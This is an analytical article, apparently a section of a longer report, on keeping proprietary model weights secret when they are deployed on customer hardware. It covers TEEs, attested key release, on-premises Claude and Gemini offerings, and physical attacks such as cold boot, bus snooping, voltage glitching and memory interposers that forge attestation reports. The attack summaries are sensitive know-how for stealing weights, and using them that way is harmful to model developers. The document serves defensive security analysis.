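The designers tested Amulet on a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super GPU and Intel's SGX, a TEE built into some Intel processors. They used 12 models: the image models AlexNet, VGG16 and five sizes of ResNet, and the language models BERT and four sizes of GPT-2. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on the same GPU without protection, and about 2.9 times as long for every size of GPT-2. For the image models, Amulet was 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything inside the TEE. It also took roughly a third to half as long as TEESlice and TSQP, a scheme that scales weights.

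The masked models chose the same label as the originals in every test. Rounding errors grew with model size, but adding a normalisation step at the end reduced them.

The masked files are larger, mainly because of the matrices for the activation functions. ResNet-18 grew from 43 to 56 MB and ResNet-152 from 223 to 677 MB. Language models on phones and PCs would probably grow more, because they usually store each weight as a small whole number in one byte or less, and masking turns these numbers into arbitrary fractions. At four bytes each, the 8 billion weights of Llama-3-8B would take up 32 GB instead of 8.

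The speed figures also leave out preparation. Before each request, the TEE has to generate fresh masks, which took 0.7 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. It can do this while the device is idle, and the tests needed only one set of masks per request because the task was classifying a sentence. A chatbot runs its model once for each token. If every run needs new masks, as the design suggests, a 500-token answer from this model would need about six minutes of preparation.

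### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptographers can also compute on hidden data without a TEE. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) splits each secret number into shares and gives them to different computers. For example, if every sum keeps only its last two digits, 7 can be split into 58 and 49, which add up to 107, or 07. Each share alone looks random. The computers can add shared numbers without contacting each other, but they must exchange messages for each multiplication and many more for functions such as GELU.

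Zhang, Zheng and Lou (2026) report in *SecureRouter*, citing earlier work, that a BERT model that normally answers in less than a second can need more than 60 seconds under MPC. Their system roughly halves the time by sending easy questions to smaller models. To hide weights from a device owner with MPC, the model's maker would have to hold one of the shares and take part in every answer, so the model could not work offline.

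Homomorphic encryption needs no such exchange but is slower still. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes for each token that Llama 3 8B generates. For the much smaller BERT, *MOAI* (2026) reports 2.36 minutes per input, averaged over 256 inputs.

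These homomorphic systems also protect the customer rather than the model's maker. The customer encrypts the prompt, and the server computes on it with readable weights, so the maker can't read the customer's data. *FHEON* (2025), a toolkit for building such systems, mentions encrypting the weights as well, but only as a possible extension.

If a maker sent out homomorphically encrypted weights, the customer's computer would produce an encrypted answer that only the maker's key could decrypt. The maker would have to decrypt every answer on its own server or put the key in a TEE on the customer's device. If the device has a TEE, masking is far faster than homomorphic encryption, assuming the masking is secure.

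## Proprietary models on customers' own servers

Current server processors from AMD and Intel, together with Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs, can run a whole model in protected memory, a technique called confidential computing. A customer who buys new servers therefore does not need a masking scheme such as Amulet. Cloud companies first offered confidential computing to reassure customers that cloud staff could not read their data. A model company can use the same hardware to install its weights on a customer's server without letting the customer read them.

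### Why customers want the model in their own building

Some customers cannot send their data to a model company's servers. Local rules require Akbank, a Turkish bank, to keep its systems and data in Turkey, according to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026). Forlex, a Brazilian legal technology company, reports that Brazilian law firms have strict confidentiality duties and that many need to keep client data in their own data centres. Governments have similar concerns about sovereignty. Amazon's *New AWS AI Factories transform customers’ existing infrastructure into high-performance AI environments* also points out that some organisations have already paid for space and electricity.

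These customers have often had to build their own models or use open ones, according to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. Open models have improved, and Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that more and more companies run them on their own equipment. A company that keeps its proprietary model on its own servers may therefore lose these customers.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices to reduce the risk of theft. This is a reason not to put proprietary models on customers' own servers, because a machine in a bank's data centre is a local device to the model company, even if the bank considers it a secure server.

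### A customer with administrator rights

A server's administrator can do everything a phone owner with root access can, and more. Servers usually run software in virtual machines, and on ordinary hardware the administrator's hypervisor can read all of a virtual machine's memory. The administrator can also copy the disks, choose which software starts and open the case. An encrypted file format such as *CryptoTensors* therefore protects the weights only until the customer's server receives the key.

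NVIDIA describes three parties that distrust one another. The model's owner fears that whoever runs the servers will copy the weights. The operator fears that the model company's software contains malicious code. The owners of the data fear that either of the others will read their data. In a bank's own data centre, the bank is both the operator and the owner of the data, so only two parties remain, but their interests conflict more directly. The model company wants a sealed virtual machine that the bank cannot look into, and the bank has to run that machine next to its most sensitive records. It helps if both sides can inspect the software before it is sealed.

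### Attested key release, step by step

The model company can publish the encrypted weights or hand them over on a disk. What it controls is the key, which it releases only to a machine that proves what it is running. A program called a key broker makes the decision. The exchange, as NVIDIA and the security company OPAQUE describe it with small differences, runs as follows:

1. **Start.** The customer's server starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain. The GPU starts in its confidential mode.
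2. **Measure.** The processor computes a measurement, a hash of the software that the virtual machine started with.
3. **Challenge.** The software inside asks the broker for the model's key. The broker replies with a random number that is valid only once.
4. **Sign.** The software creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor then signs a report that contains the measurement and ties it to the random number and the public key. The GPU signs a report on its own state.
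5. **Check.** The broker follows each signature back to the chip's manufacturer, confirms that nobody has revoked the certificates, and compares the measurement with a list of approved ones.
6. **Release.** If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it.
7. **Load.** The software recovers the key, decrypts the weights inside protected memory and passes them to the GPU.

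The measurement in the second step has to cover several components, such as the firmware, the kernel and the program that runs the model. A common method is to fold each one into a running value:

mₙ = H(mₙ₋₁ ‖ H(cₙ))

Here cₙ is the nth component, H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. If the customer changes one byte of the kernel, its hash changes, and so does every later value. The customer cannot restore the approved final value by loading something else afterwards, because nobody knows how to find an input that produces a chosen hash.

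The temporary public key in the fourth step prevents a customer from using one server's report to obtain the model's key on another. Suppose a customer has two servers, one running the approved software and one running a modified version that saves the weights. The modified server could pass the broker's random number to the approved server, which would return a genuine report. Without the temporary key, the modified server could present that report as its own and receive the model's key in readable form. With it, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only the approved server, which holds the private half, can decrypt it.

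### Confidential containers

NVIDIA's reference architecture fits this exchange into Kubernetes, a system for running software across groups of servers. Kubernetes normally starts programs in containers, which share the host's kernel, so the host's administrator can look inside them. An open-source project called Confidential Containers instead runs each group of containers in its own small virtual machine with a minimal operating system. A program inside the virtual machine, the attestation agent, contacts the key broker to get the model's key. The customer's staff can keep using the Kubernetes tools they know, and the model company does not have to rewrite its software.

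The design treats the host's operating system and the hypervisor as hostile. According to NVIDIA, an administrator who inspects memory, searches the disks or attaches a debugger should learn nothing about the weights. The virtual machine unpacks the model company's software inside protected memory, so the host cannot alter it during loading.

NVIDIA excludes application flaws, service interruptions, protection that does not rest on hardware, and the security of networks and storage. Because storage is excluded, the RAM-only rule still applies. The host controls the disk that receives swapped memory and converted copies of the model, so the virtual machine has to encrypt anything it writes there. Interruptions matter less here than in a public cloud, since a customer that shuts down the model on its own server mainly harms itself.

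### What the GPU encrypts and what it only isolates

NVIDIA describes its confidential GPUs as running "memory-encrypted AI workloads", which can give a wrong impression of where the encryption is. On the H100, a widely used model from 2022, different parts of the system have different protection:

| Where the weights are | Protection with an H100 |
|---|---|
| Main memory of the protected virtual machine | The CPU encrypts it |
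| Connection between CPU and GPU | Both ends encrypt the traffic |
| The GPU's own memory | Isolated, not encrypted |
| Direct connections between GPUs | Not encrypted |

The GPU's memory holds unencrypted weights while the model runs. A hardware firewall inside the chip blocks requests from the host, much as TrustZone's memory circuit blocks requests from Android. The H100's memory chips are in the same package as its processor, so an attacker would have to tap connections inside the package, which is far harder than tapping the sockets on a server's main board. TrustZone phones also rely on isolation alone, but their memory chips are usually easier to reach.

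The direct connections between GPUs matter for the largest models, which do not fit on one GPU. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, enough for ten copies of Llama-3-8B at one byte per weight but much too little for a model with a trillion weights. The software has to spread such a model over many GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption to these connections.

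Encrypting the traffic between CPU and GPU takes the most time while the model loads. The *CryptoTensors* prototype decrypted a single tensor at about 5.7 GB per second, and at that speed one pass over 80 GB of weights takes 14 seconds. Afterwards the weights stay on the GPU, and only prompts and answers cross the connection. At four bytes per token, a prompt of 1,000 tokens is 4 KB, which takes less than a thousandth of a second to encrypt.

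### The Weight Custody Manifest

The exchange leaves open who decides which software counts as approved and how the customer can check the terms. Each model company could answer these questions differently. In September 2026, OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, released a proposed common format, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Imran Siddique of OPAQUE described its aim by saying that "WCM protects the model from the customer." Companies increasingly ask AI laboratories for models they can run on infrastructure the companies control, and Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* notes that a contract alone gives the model's builder no technical way to enforce its terms there.

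Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest is a small file that identifies one set of weights and lists the conditions for unlocking it. These include the measurements of approved serving software and the hardware evidence that the key broker must require, such as reports from both the GPU and the CPU. The model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key broker, both sign the manifest.

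A WCM broker keeps its own record of which manifest it accepts and ignores any other, even one with valid signatures. This blocks an attack that *CryptoTensors* relies on its key server to prevent, in which someone alters the policy and signs it with their own key.

The protected software must renew its authorisation to use the weights at a set interval. If it fails to do so, it must stop answering and wipe the key. A builder can therefore withdraw access from a customer who breaks the contract, or from all customers if researchers find a flaw in the approved software. The software must also erase the weights from the virtual machine's memory and the GPU, because those copies are already readable. Siddique concedes in an article for the Agentic AI Foundation that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that a production system has erased anything from memory.

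### What OPAQUE tested

WCM is a developer preview, and its specification has not reached version 1.0. Help Net Security and Siddique's article describe several exercises, which support rather different conclusions:

| Exercise | Conditions | What a success establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Public example | Broker and model software in one ordinary Python process, with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key | The broker's logic accepts and refuses as intended |
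| 91 conformance tests | Invented certificate authorities; no cryptographic check of GPU evidence | The code follows OPAQUE's specification |
| OPAQUE's own hardware runs | An Nvidia H100, and AMD and Intel confidential servers on Azure and Google Cloud | The exchange works with real chips |
| Two independent builds compared | 5,948 identical output files | Others can rebuild the software and get the same result |

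Siddique ran the public example for the article. The broker released the placeholder key to software whose measurement was on the accepted list and refused it to software with a different measurement. The example does not load model weights or start a protected virtual machine.

The 91 tests are divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases. The levels cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, the handling of the key while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models, presumably in that order. If so, about three quarters of the cases concern signatures and key release, and only 12 concern the period after the customer's machine has the key, when the weights are readable. OPAQUE wrote both the specification and the tests, and Siddique calls the result a self-test, not an independent certification.

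The hardware runs are the strongest evidence, but they took place partly in public clouds, where Microsoft and Google control the buildings, whereas a bank that runs the model on its own premises has physical control of the machines. None of the exercises involved an attacker trying to extract the weights, so they show that a machine working as intended can obtain a key, but not how well the arrangement resists one that has been tampered with.

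### Claude in a customer's data centre

A model company can also take administrator rights away from the customer altogether. On 2 December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and Anthropic announced that customers could run Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centres for the first time. The service uses AWS AI Factories, a product AWS had launched a year earlier. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way.

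According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), the customer provides the space and power, and AWS installs and runs the machines, which contain Nvidia GPUs or Amazon's own Trainium chips. Employees reach Claude through Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several companies. Prompts and answers stay within the customer's security perimeter. Akbank, Forlex and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras are interested, though Petrobras is still exploring whether the offer makes technical and economic sense. According to Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, the models include Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with the more powerful Fable available only in some regions.

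A customer who cannot log in to the machine that holds the weights is a much weaker attacker than one with root access. Unless they are prepared to open the hardware, the bank's staff become queriers, the attackers described earlier who can send prompts and read answers.

According to Amazon, the system protects the customer's data using Nitro, AWS's own combination of hardware and software for running virtual machines. AWS says Nitro gives AWS operators no way to access customers' virtual machines. The newest version, Nitro v7, extends what AWS calls zero operator access to Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs. Infobae, again citing TechCrunch, names Nitro v7 as one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments.

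Amazon's only statement about the weights is that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic". Its description of the design does not disclose the requirements, whether the weights stay encrypted until a machine passes attestation, or who holds the key. Older AWS documents suggest some likely elements. HKU SPACE's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, a copy of an AWS post, explains that the parts of Bedrock that handle weights carry signed measurements from a security chip called NitroTPM, but this describes Bedrock in general and may not apply to what AWS installs in a customer's building. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes machine images that a customer can use to lock out even its own staff. AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS had made this a goal for AI workloads, along with keeping model weights away from whoever operates the infrastructure.

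When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for its more capable models in May 2025, it included limits on how fast data can leave its own systems that store the weights. Such a limit works because weights are large. At 1 MB per second, copying out a 1 TB model would take more than 11 days, long enough for someone to notice. It is unclear whether the machines in customers' buildings have such a limit.

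In the NVIDIA architecture, which uses Confidential Containers, the customer runs the servers and the model company relies on the chip makers' signatures. In an AWS AI Factory, Anthropic relies on AWS, which designs Nitro, operates the machines and issues the attestations for its own platform. This may be a reasonable choice, since AWS has a reputation to protect and a long business relationship with Anthropic, but it leaves customers who insist on administering their own servers without Claude.

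### Gemini without an internet connection

Google announced earlier, in April 2025, that its Gemini models would run on Google Distributed Cloud, its hardware and software for customers' own data centres. In August 2025 it made them generally available on the air-gapped version, which has no connection to the internet or to Google. Gemini runs there on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Google and Nvidia say confidential computing protects both the customer's prompts and Google's model. Google or a partner company can operate the installation.

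An air-gapped Gemini suits defence ministries and intelligence agencies, which may not allow any outside connection. It also makes key release harder, because the machine cannot request a key from a broker at Google's headquarters each time it starts. Either the broker has to be inside the customer's building or the key has to stay in local hardware. A broker inside the building also needs protection from the customer, for example its own protected virtual machine or a tamper-resistant security module. Google also cannot monitor for suspicious use from outside.

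Amazon states that model providers on AWS have no access to customers' content. As a side effect, Anthropic cannot read prompts to look for signs of distillation, although AWS could presumably still count the requests.

### Flaws in approved software

A correct measurement shows that the expected software is running, but not that the software is safe. Siddique points out that a program with a function for exporting weights still has that function after it passes attestation.

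An honest model company would remove any obvious function for exporting the weights, but serving programs have less obvious ways to expose them. Some can load extra code together with a model or write detailed debugging logs. A customer who gets the program to run their own code can read the weights, as with llama.cpp in TZ-LLM. Server programs are usually larger because they handle many users at once and spread the model over several GPUs. The customer also controls everything that enters the virtual machine, including prompts, network traffic and virtual disks, and can test malformed inputs for months without anyone noticing.

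Updates are also a problem, because every security fix changes the measurement and the builder has to approve the new version and add it to the list before customers can install it. If the old version stays on the list, a customer can go back to it and exploit its flaws, as on phones that accept outdated secure-side programs. Removing old versions promptly protects the weights but may stop the model from running for customers who have not updated yet, such as a bank that tests each change for weeks.

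### Revocation when the machine is offline

A broker can easily refuse to issue a key, but it cannot revoke one already held by a machine that has lost its connection or whose administrator has cut it. With WCM's renewals, a customer who blocks the network can delay revocation only until the next renewal is due.

The renewal interval limits how long a customer can keep using the model after the builder revokes access. With a renewal every 24 hours, that is at most a day, but a network failure longer than a day also stops a paying customer's service. With a renewal every 30 days, a week-long failure does no harm, but a revoked customer may keep access for a month. An air-gapped installation would need someone to carry renewals in by hand, or an on-site broker that the builder can't revoke remotely.

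Expiry also depends on a clock. An ordinary virtual machine gets its time from the host, and an administrator who controls the host could keep setting the clock back so the authorisation never expires. Siddique tells deployment teams to connect renewal to a suitable time source. Some newer processors give protected virtual machines a counter that the hypervisor cannot change, which should be enough to measure how long the machine has run since its last renewal.

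Expiry and wiping also work only while the approved software does what the builder expects, so the builder cannot revoke a customer's access once the customer has found a way around that software.

### Stolen signing keys

The exchange depends on a signing key inside the chip staying secret. The broker can't inspect the customer's machine and receives only a message whose signature traces back to AMD, Intel or Nvidia. An attacker who extracts such a key from a chip can use an ordinary program to sign a report that claims the approved measurement, a fresh random number and an active confidential mode. The report will pass every check, and the broker will send the model's key to a machine with no protection. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key used was authorised or stolen, and that researchers have carried out physical attacks on confidential computing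 chips.

Manufacturers can revoke a key's certificate if they know the key has been stolen, and the broker checks for this before it releases anything. But a key stolen without their knowledge keeps its valid certificate. A broker can make stolen keys less useful by accepting only specific chips that the model company has registered in advance. This would stop someone who extracts a key from a second-hand server bought elsewhere, but not a customer who extracts one from the registered chips in its own building.

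## Attacks on the memory hardware

A customer who wants the signing key from a server in its own building can open the case and attach instruments, as can the owner of a phone or a car. Such a laboratory attacker doesn't need a flaw in the operating system or the approved software.

Memory chips keep their contents for a short time after the power goes off. An attacker with the right instruments can tap the wires that carry data between chips, and a chip's power use and radio emissions vary with the numbers it processes. An attacker can also disturb a chip, for example by briefly lowering its supply voltage, so that it makes a mistake such as accepting unsigned software.

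### RAM after the power goes off

RAM-only inference relies on memory being empty once a device is off. In 2008, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues showed in *Lest We Remember* that ordinary RAM keeps its contents for several seconds without power, even at room temperature and outside the computer. They called reading these leftover contents a cold-boot attack. They also found ways to rebuild encryption keys after some bits had decayed. According to the Pwnie Awards, a prize for security research, their software defeated the disk encryption of Windows, OS X and Linux. *Lest We Remember* discusses partial defences but offers no simple remedy.

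A model recovered from memory still works with a few wrong weights, whereas a recovered encryption key is useless if even one bit is wrong. In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) applied the cold boot attack to models running on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a small accelerator that plugs into another computer. They read the memory of the Raspberry Pi that controlled the stick, not the stick's own memory. Intel's OpenVINO software supports encrypted models, but this did not prevent the attack because OpenVINO has to decrypt the model on the Pi before sending it to the stick.

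The researchers cooled the memory with an air duster and estimated that the attack cost under $10. In 100 trials on each of six small image models, they recovered the architecture every time and the weights with an error rate of 0.04%. The copies lost at most 0.5% of the originals' accuracy. For one model, the copy also misclassified 97.66% of the altered images that the original misclassified.

The researchers recovered 99.96% of the memory at −30 °C but only 62% at −10 °C. Repeating the attack hardly helped, because the errors tended to occur in the same bits. With the higher error rates that Halderman and colleagues had reported, the copied models lost up to 70% of their accuracy. Further training on the original model's answers brought most of them back to within about 10% of the original's accuracy.

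The attack may work less well on a compressed language model. Won and colleagues tested models that stored each weight in four bytes, in a format where the most damaging errors produce extremely large or small numbers that are easy to spot. In a one-byte format, every possible value is a plausible weight. An error rate of 0.04% would also leave 3.2 million wrong weights in a model with 8 billion, and they tested nothing near that size.

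The model must also be in memory when the attacker gets access to the device. An attacker can recover nothing this way from a laptop that has been off for an hour, but may be able to recover data from one that is asleep with the model loaded.

### Data on the wires between chips

A graphics card receives its weights over PCIe, the standard connection inside a PC or server, and on ordinary cards this traffic is not encrypted. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2021) recorded only this traffic, assuming that the main processor and the card were each well protected, for instance by a TEE and an encrypted disk.

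The researchers tested three Nvidia cards and three image models with 0.27 to 15 million weights. Processing one image generated up to several million data packets, of which only 1% to 2% were useful. Nvidia doesn't publish the format of its commands, so the researchers first had to work it out using models they knew. After that, rebuilding an unknown model took 5 to 17 minutes. On 10,000 test images, each copy was exactly as accurate as the original.

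Model size is an obstacle here too. The recording instrument could store 4 GB in each direction, and a 500 MB model produced slightly more traffic than that. At the same ratio, an 8 GB model would produce more than 64 GB, the total memory of the larger instrument that Zhu and colleagues suggest. They also propose recording a large model in parts, but did not try it.

Cheaper equipment has the same weakness. In a thesis on Intel's stick, Treff recovered a model perfectly by recording the USB traffic as the host computer loaded it.

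Nvidia's H100 prevents this by encrypting the connection. Masking the weights first, as Amulet does, should also help, since the traffic then contains only what the GPU's owner could already read.

### Power use and radiation

The values a chip processes affect how many of its transistors switch, which changes its power draw and radio emissions. An attacker can guess a weight, predict the emissions for several inputs, and keep the guess whose predictions best match the measurements.

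Suppose a chip's emissions grow with the number of 1s in the binary form of a result, and the chip multiplies an unknown weight by the inputs 1, 3 and 5. A weight of 3 gives 3, 9 and 15, which contain two, two and four 1s. A weight of 5 gives 5, 15 and 25, which contain two, four and three. If the third input produces the strongest signal, the weight is more likely to be 3 than 5.

Accelerators make this harder by doing many multiplications at once. In *Extracting Machine Learning Models from IoT ML Accelerators*, Treff, Tiemann and colleagues (2021) used an oscilloscope that cost under $500 to recover the structure of a model on Intel's stick, but not its weights. They cite Chmielewski and Weissbart, who recovered a model's structure on the Jetson Nano, Nvidia's small computer for devices such as cameras and robots.

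Those two researchers and their colleagues later did recover weights from such chips. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski et al., 2025) used the radio emissions of edge GPUs, the class of chip in the Jetson Nano, to extract the weights of realistic convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images. The method tests guesses against partial sums that involve only a few weights. If a chip combined four one-byte weights before producing a measurable result, an attacker who had to guess them together would face 4.3 billion combinations.

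Language models are also far larger than the networks the researchers attacked. At one second per weight, analyzing 8 billion weights would take one machine about 250 years. The attack is a serious risk for a company with a small image model in a camera, but the owner of a large language model faces a greater risk from a tapped wire or a stolen key.

Emissions can also expose the customer's data. *Leaking at the Edge*, a 2026 paper on Google's Coral Edge TPU accelerator, describes how to reconstruct the images the chip is processing, not the weights.

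### Tesla's driver-assistance computer

In December 2023, a team from the Technical University of Berlin showed that an owner of the computer behind Tesla's Autopilot can gain root access to it. They briefly disturbed its supply voltage, which made it accept software that its signature check should have rejected. The team bought the board from a scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. Notebookcheck reports that the tools cost €600.

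The announcement of their talk, CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), lists code, user data and cryptographic keys among the things they could extract, but does not list the driving models. Keysight, which sells testing equipment, reports in its *Security Highlight* (2024) that the researchers obtained some of Tesla's proprietary material, but that encryption kept other data out of reach. The case is therefore evidence that a cheap voltage fault can defeat secure boot, but not that anyone copied Tesla's weights.

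A similar attack on Tesla's newer computer, Hardware 4, came closer to the models. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts on one chip. They made about 33 attempts a second, so a success took around six seconds on average.

Hardware 4 protects the weights in much the same way as TZ-LLM. Tesla's server sends an encrypted key to the weights, a co-processor decrypts the key, and the weights become readable only in the neural processor's secure memory. But the decrypted key passes through the co-processor's memory, and Kühnapfel and colleagues list the key among what an attacker can extract. Anyone with that key and the encrypted files could decrypt the weights without reading the secure memory. The researchers do not report having done so.

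The chip's root keys seem to be safe. The researchers recommend storing keys in hardware slots, which let the encryption circuit use a key without copying it into memory.

A laboratory attack can also reveal a flaw that other people can exploit without repeating the laboratory work. In *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, Katze (2025) used fault injection to read the built-in boot code of Nvidia's Tegra X2 chip, then found a flaw in it that can be exploited over USB. The flaw affects every Tegra X2, including those in Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5, and no update can fix it.

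### Why encrypted server memory leaks

TrustZone leaves memory unencrypted, but servers with confidential computing encrypt everything that leaves the processor. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that AMD's chips do this in the memory controllers, with a separate key for each protected virtual machine. A cold-boot attack on such a server yields only unreadable data, since the keys stay inside the processor.

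The weak point is the mode of operation. AMD and Intel use AES in the XTS mode or a close relative, which encrypts each 16-byte block P as

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E is AES with the machine's key, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and T depends on the block's address in memory. Two equal blocks at different addresses produce different output, so the pattern of repeated zeros that ECB reveals does not appear. But T stays the same each time the processor writes to one address. If a program stores the same value there twice, the same encrypted bytes cross the wires twice. AMD's move from 128-bit to 256-bit keys does not change this.

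An observer can therefore build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their contents. If a program always stores either "yes" or "no" at some address, only two encrypted values appear there, and an observer who works out which is which can read every later value at that address without the key.

Weights are poorly suited to a dictionary attack because a block of 16 one-byte weights can take 2^128 values and the weights don't change while the model runs. The intermediate results that the processor writes to memory during a calculation may reveal more. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that recovered model weights from patterns in encrypted memory.

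Signing keys are much easier to attack this way. To sign a report, software typically splits a secret number into short pieces and uses each piece to pick an entry from a table. With 4-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries. An observer who knows each entry's encrypted form can see which one the program picked, and so learns 4 bits of the secret at a time.

Using a fresh starting value for every write would prevent this, and Intel's older TEE for consumer processors worked that way. But that TEE could encrypt only 512 MB, and Intel wanted to support 1 TB on servers. Processors usually handle memory in lines of 64 bytes. With the 12-byte starting value and 16-byte tag that GCM normally uses, each line would need 28 extra bytes, or 448 GB for every terabyte. Practical designs use smaller values, but they still take up memory and reduce speed.

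### Forged reports for less than $1,000

In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. The first two affect servers with older DDR4 memory. The third, TEE.fail, extends the method to DDR5, which current servers use.

| Attack | Memory | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | The key that signs Intel's attestation reports |
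| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Read and write access to memory protected by Intel's SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel's signing key, and keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

The WireTap attack took less than $1,000 of hardware and under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) also spent less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of $170,000 for this kind of equipment. They built the interposer with simple tools and recorded the memory traffic with an outdated second-hand analyser.

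Intel lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable server chips and the Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang and colleagues attacked AMD's Zen 5 generation, which hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. That feature stops software attacks but not a physical tap on the memory wires.

The researchers took Intel's signing key from a machine that passed attestation as fully up to date. The key let them sign any report on an unprotected computer. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and ran a language model interface without a TEE. This worked because they had forged the main processor's report, which should have tied the GPU to a protected machine, and not because of a flaw in Nvidia's GPU.

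This defeats a model company's attested key release, because the broker accepts the forged report and sends the attacker the model's key. The attacker can then decrypt the shipped file with ordinary software, bypassing the GPU's protections.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract the secret from which AMD's older EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. A broker that still accepts Milan chips is therefore at risk from any customer with administrator rights.

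### The chip makers' answer

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that it does not promise its technology will stop such physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

The position is consistent with how the companies designed these products, which was to rely on a cloud provider to guard the building. In a customer's own data centre, the customer guards the building and could also be the one trying to steal the weights.

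A quick fix is unlikely. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change its memory encryption with an update to the processor's internal code, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) rules out waiting for a robust hardware fix. Newer Xeon processors offer an optional integrity check, which Intel recommends as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM. The check can detect that attack, which makes two addresses point to the same place in memory, but it does not prevent someone from reading the signals on the wires between the processor and memory.

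Some services that rely on TEEs have started to check where a machine is, or to accept only particular processors in secure locations. Intel similarly suggests that server owners identify the certificates of the machines they control. These checks don't stop a customer from tapping the memory in its own building, so the model company also has to rely on contracts, inspections and locked cabinets.

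### What an attack costs and what it gains

Equipment prices vary widely. The figures for the last three rows are estimates by Won and colleagues, based on the instruments that earlier researchers used:

| Attack | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cold boot, Raspberry Pi | Under $10 | Architecture and nearly exact weights |
| Power and radio emissions, Intel stick | Oscilloscope under $500 | Architecture only |
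| Voltage fault, Tesla Autopilot | About €600 | Root access, code and keys |
| Memory interposer, servers | Under $1,000 | Keys that forge attestation reports |
| Power measurements | $1,000 to $10,000 | Weights |
| Radio emissions | $10,000 to $100,000 | Architecture and weights |
| Faults aimed at the weights | Over $100,000 | Weights of the last layers |

Even the most expensive equipment in the table can cost less than the model an attacker would use it to steal. Zhu and colleagues put the cost of one full training run at $400,000 or more in 2020, and gave $1 million a year as an example licence fee for a model installed at a customer's site.

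Labour costs more than the tools. According to Keysight, the Berlin team needed several months just to tune its circuit for the first Tesla attack. At the salaries that Sun and colleagues assumed in their Android study, three engineers would cost about $217,500 for six months. That is slightly more than the most expensive annual licence for face recognition they found, so a company that only wants to use such a model would do better to buy a licence. An attack makes more financial sense when a model's licence costs a million dollars, or when someone has already published the method and the next attacker needs only days.

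### Countermeasures and their gaps

Putting memory in the same package as the processor removes the sockets and exposed wires that an interposer needs. But the attack in *DeepFreeze* worked on a Raspberry Pi whose memory was already mounted on the processor, because the start-up code did not clear the memory. Clearing it at every start would have stopped that form of the attack, though Won and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker may be able to disable the clearing by altering the hardware.

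| Countermeasure | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing memory at start-up | Simple cold-boot attacks | Memory modules moved to another machine |
| Memory inside the processor's package | Interposers | Weak start-up code, voltage faults, emissions |
| Current server memory encryption | Reading weights from RAM or its wires | Repeated values, and through them signing keys |
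| Encryption with fresh starting values and tags | Dictionaries, altered and replayed data | Voltage faults, emissions |
| Keys in hardware slots | Copying a key out of memory | Use of the key by someone who controls the device |
| Tamper detection | Many attempts to open or disturb the device | Attackers who find a way around the sensors |

Tamper sensors inside the chip can detect an abnormal voltage and reset the processor before the fault takes effect. Keysight was surprised that Tesla's chip had no such protection. Around the device, a switch or a fine mesh of wires can trigger erasure of the keys when someone opens the case, as in many payment terminals.

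A server that runs a proprietary model can tolerate having its keys erased by a false alarm, because it can request new ones from the key broker. The broker should withhold them until somebody has inspected the server. Otherwise, an attacker could install an interposer during the alarm and continue the attack once the new keys arrive. The sensors also need power, usually from a battery, while the server is off or in transit. An attacker who obtains the server before the model company seals it can avoid the sensors altogether.
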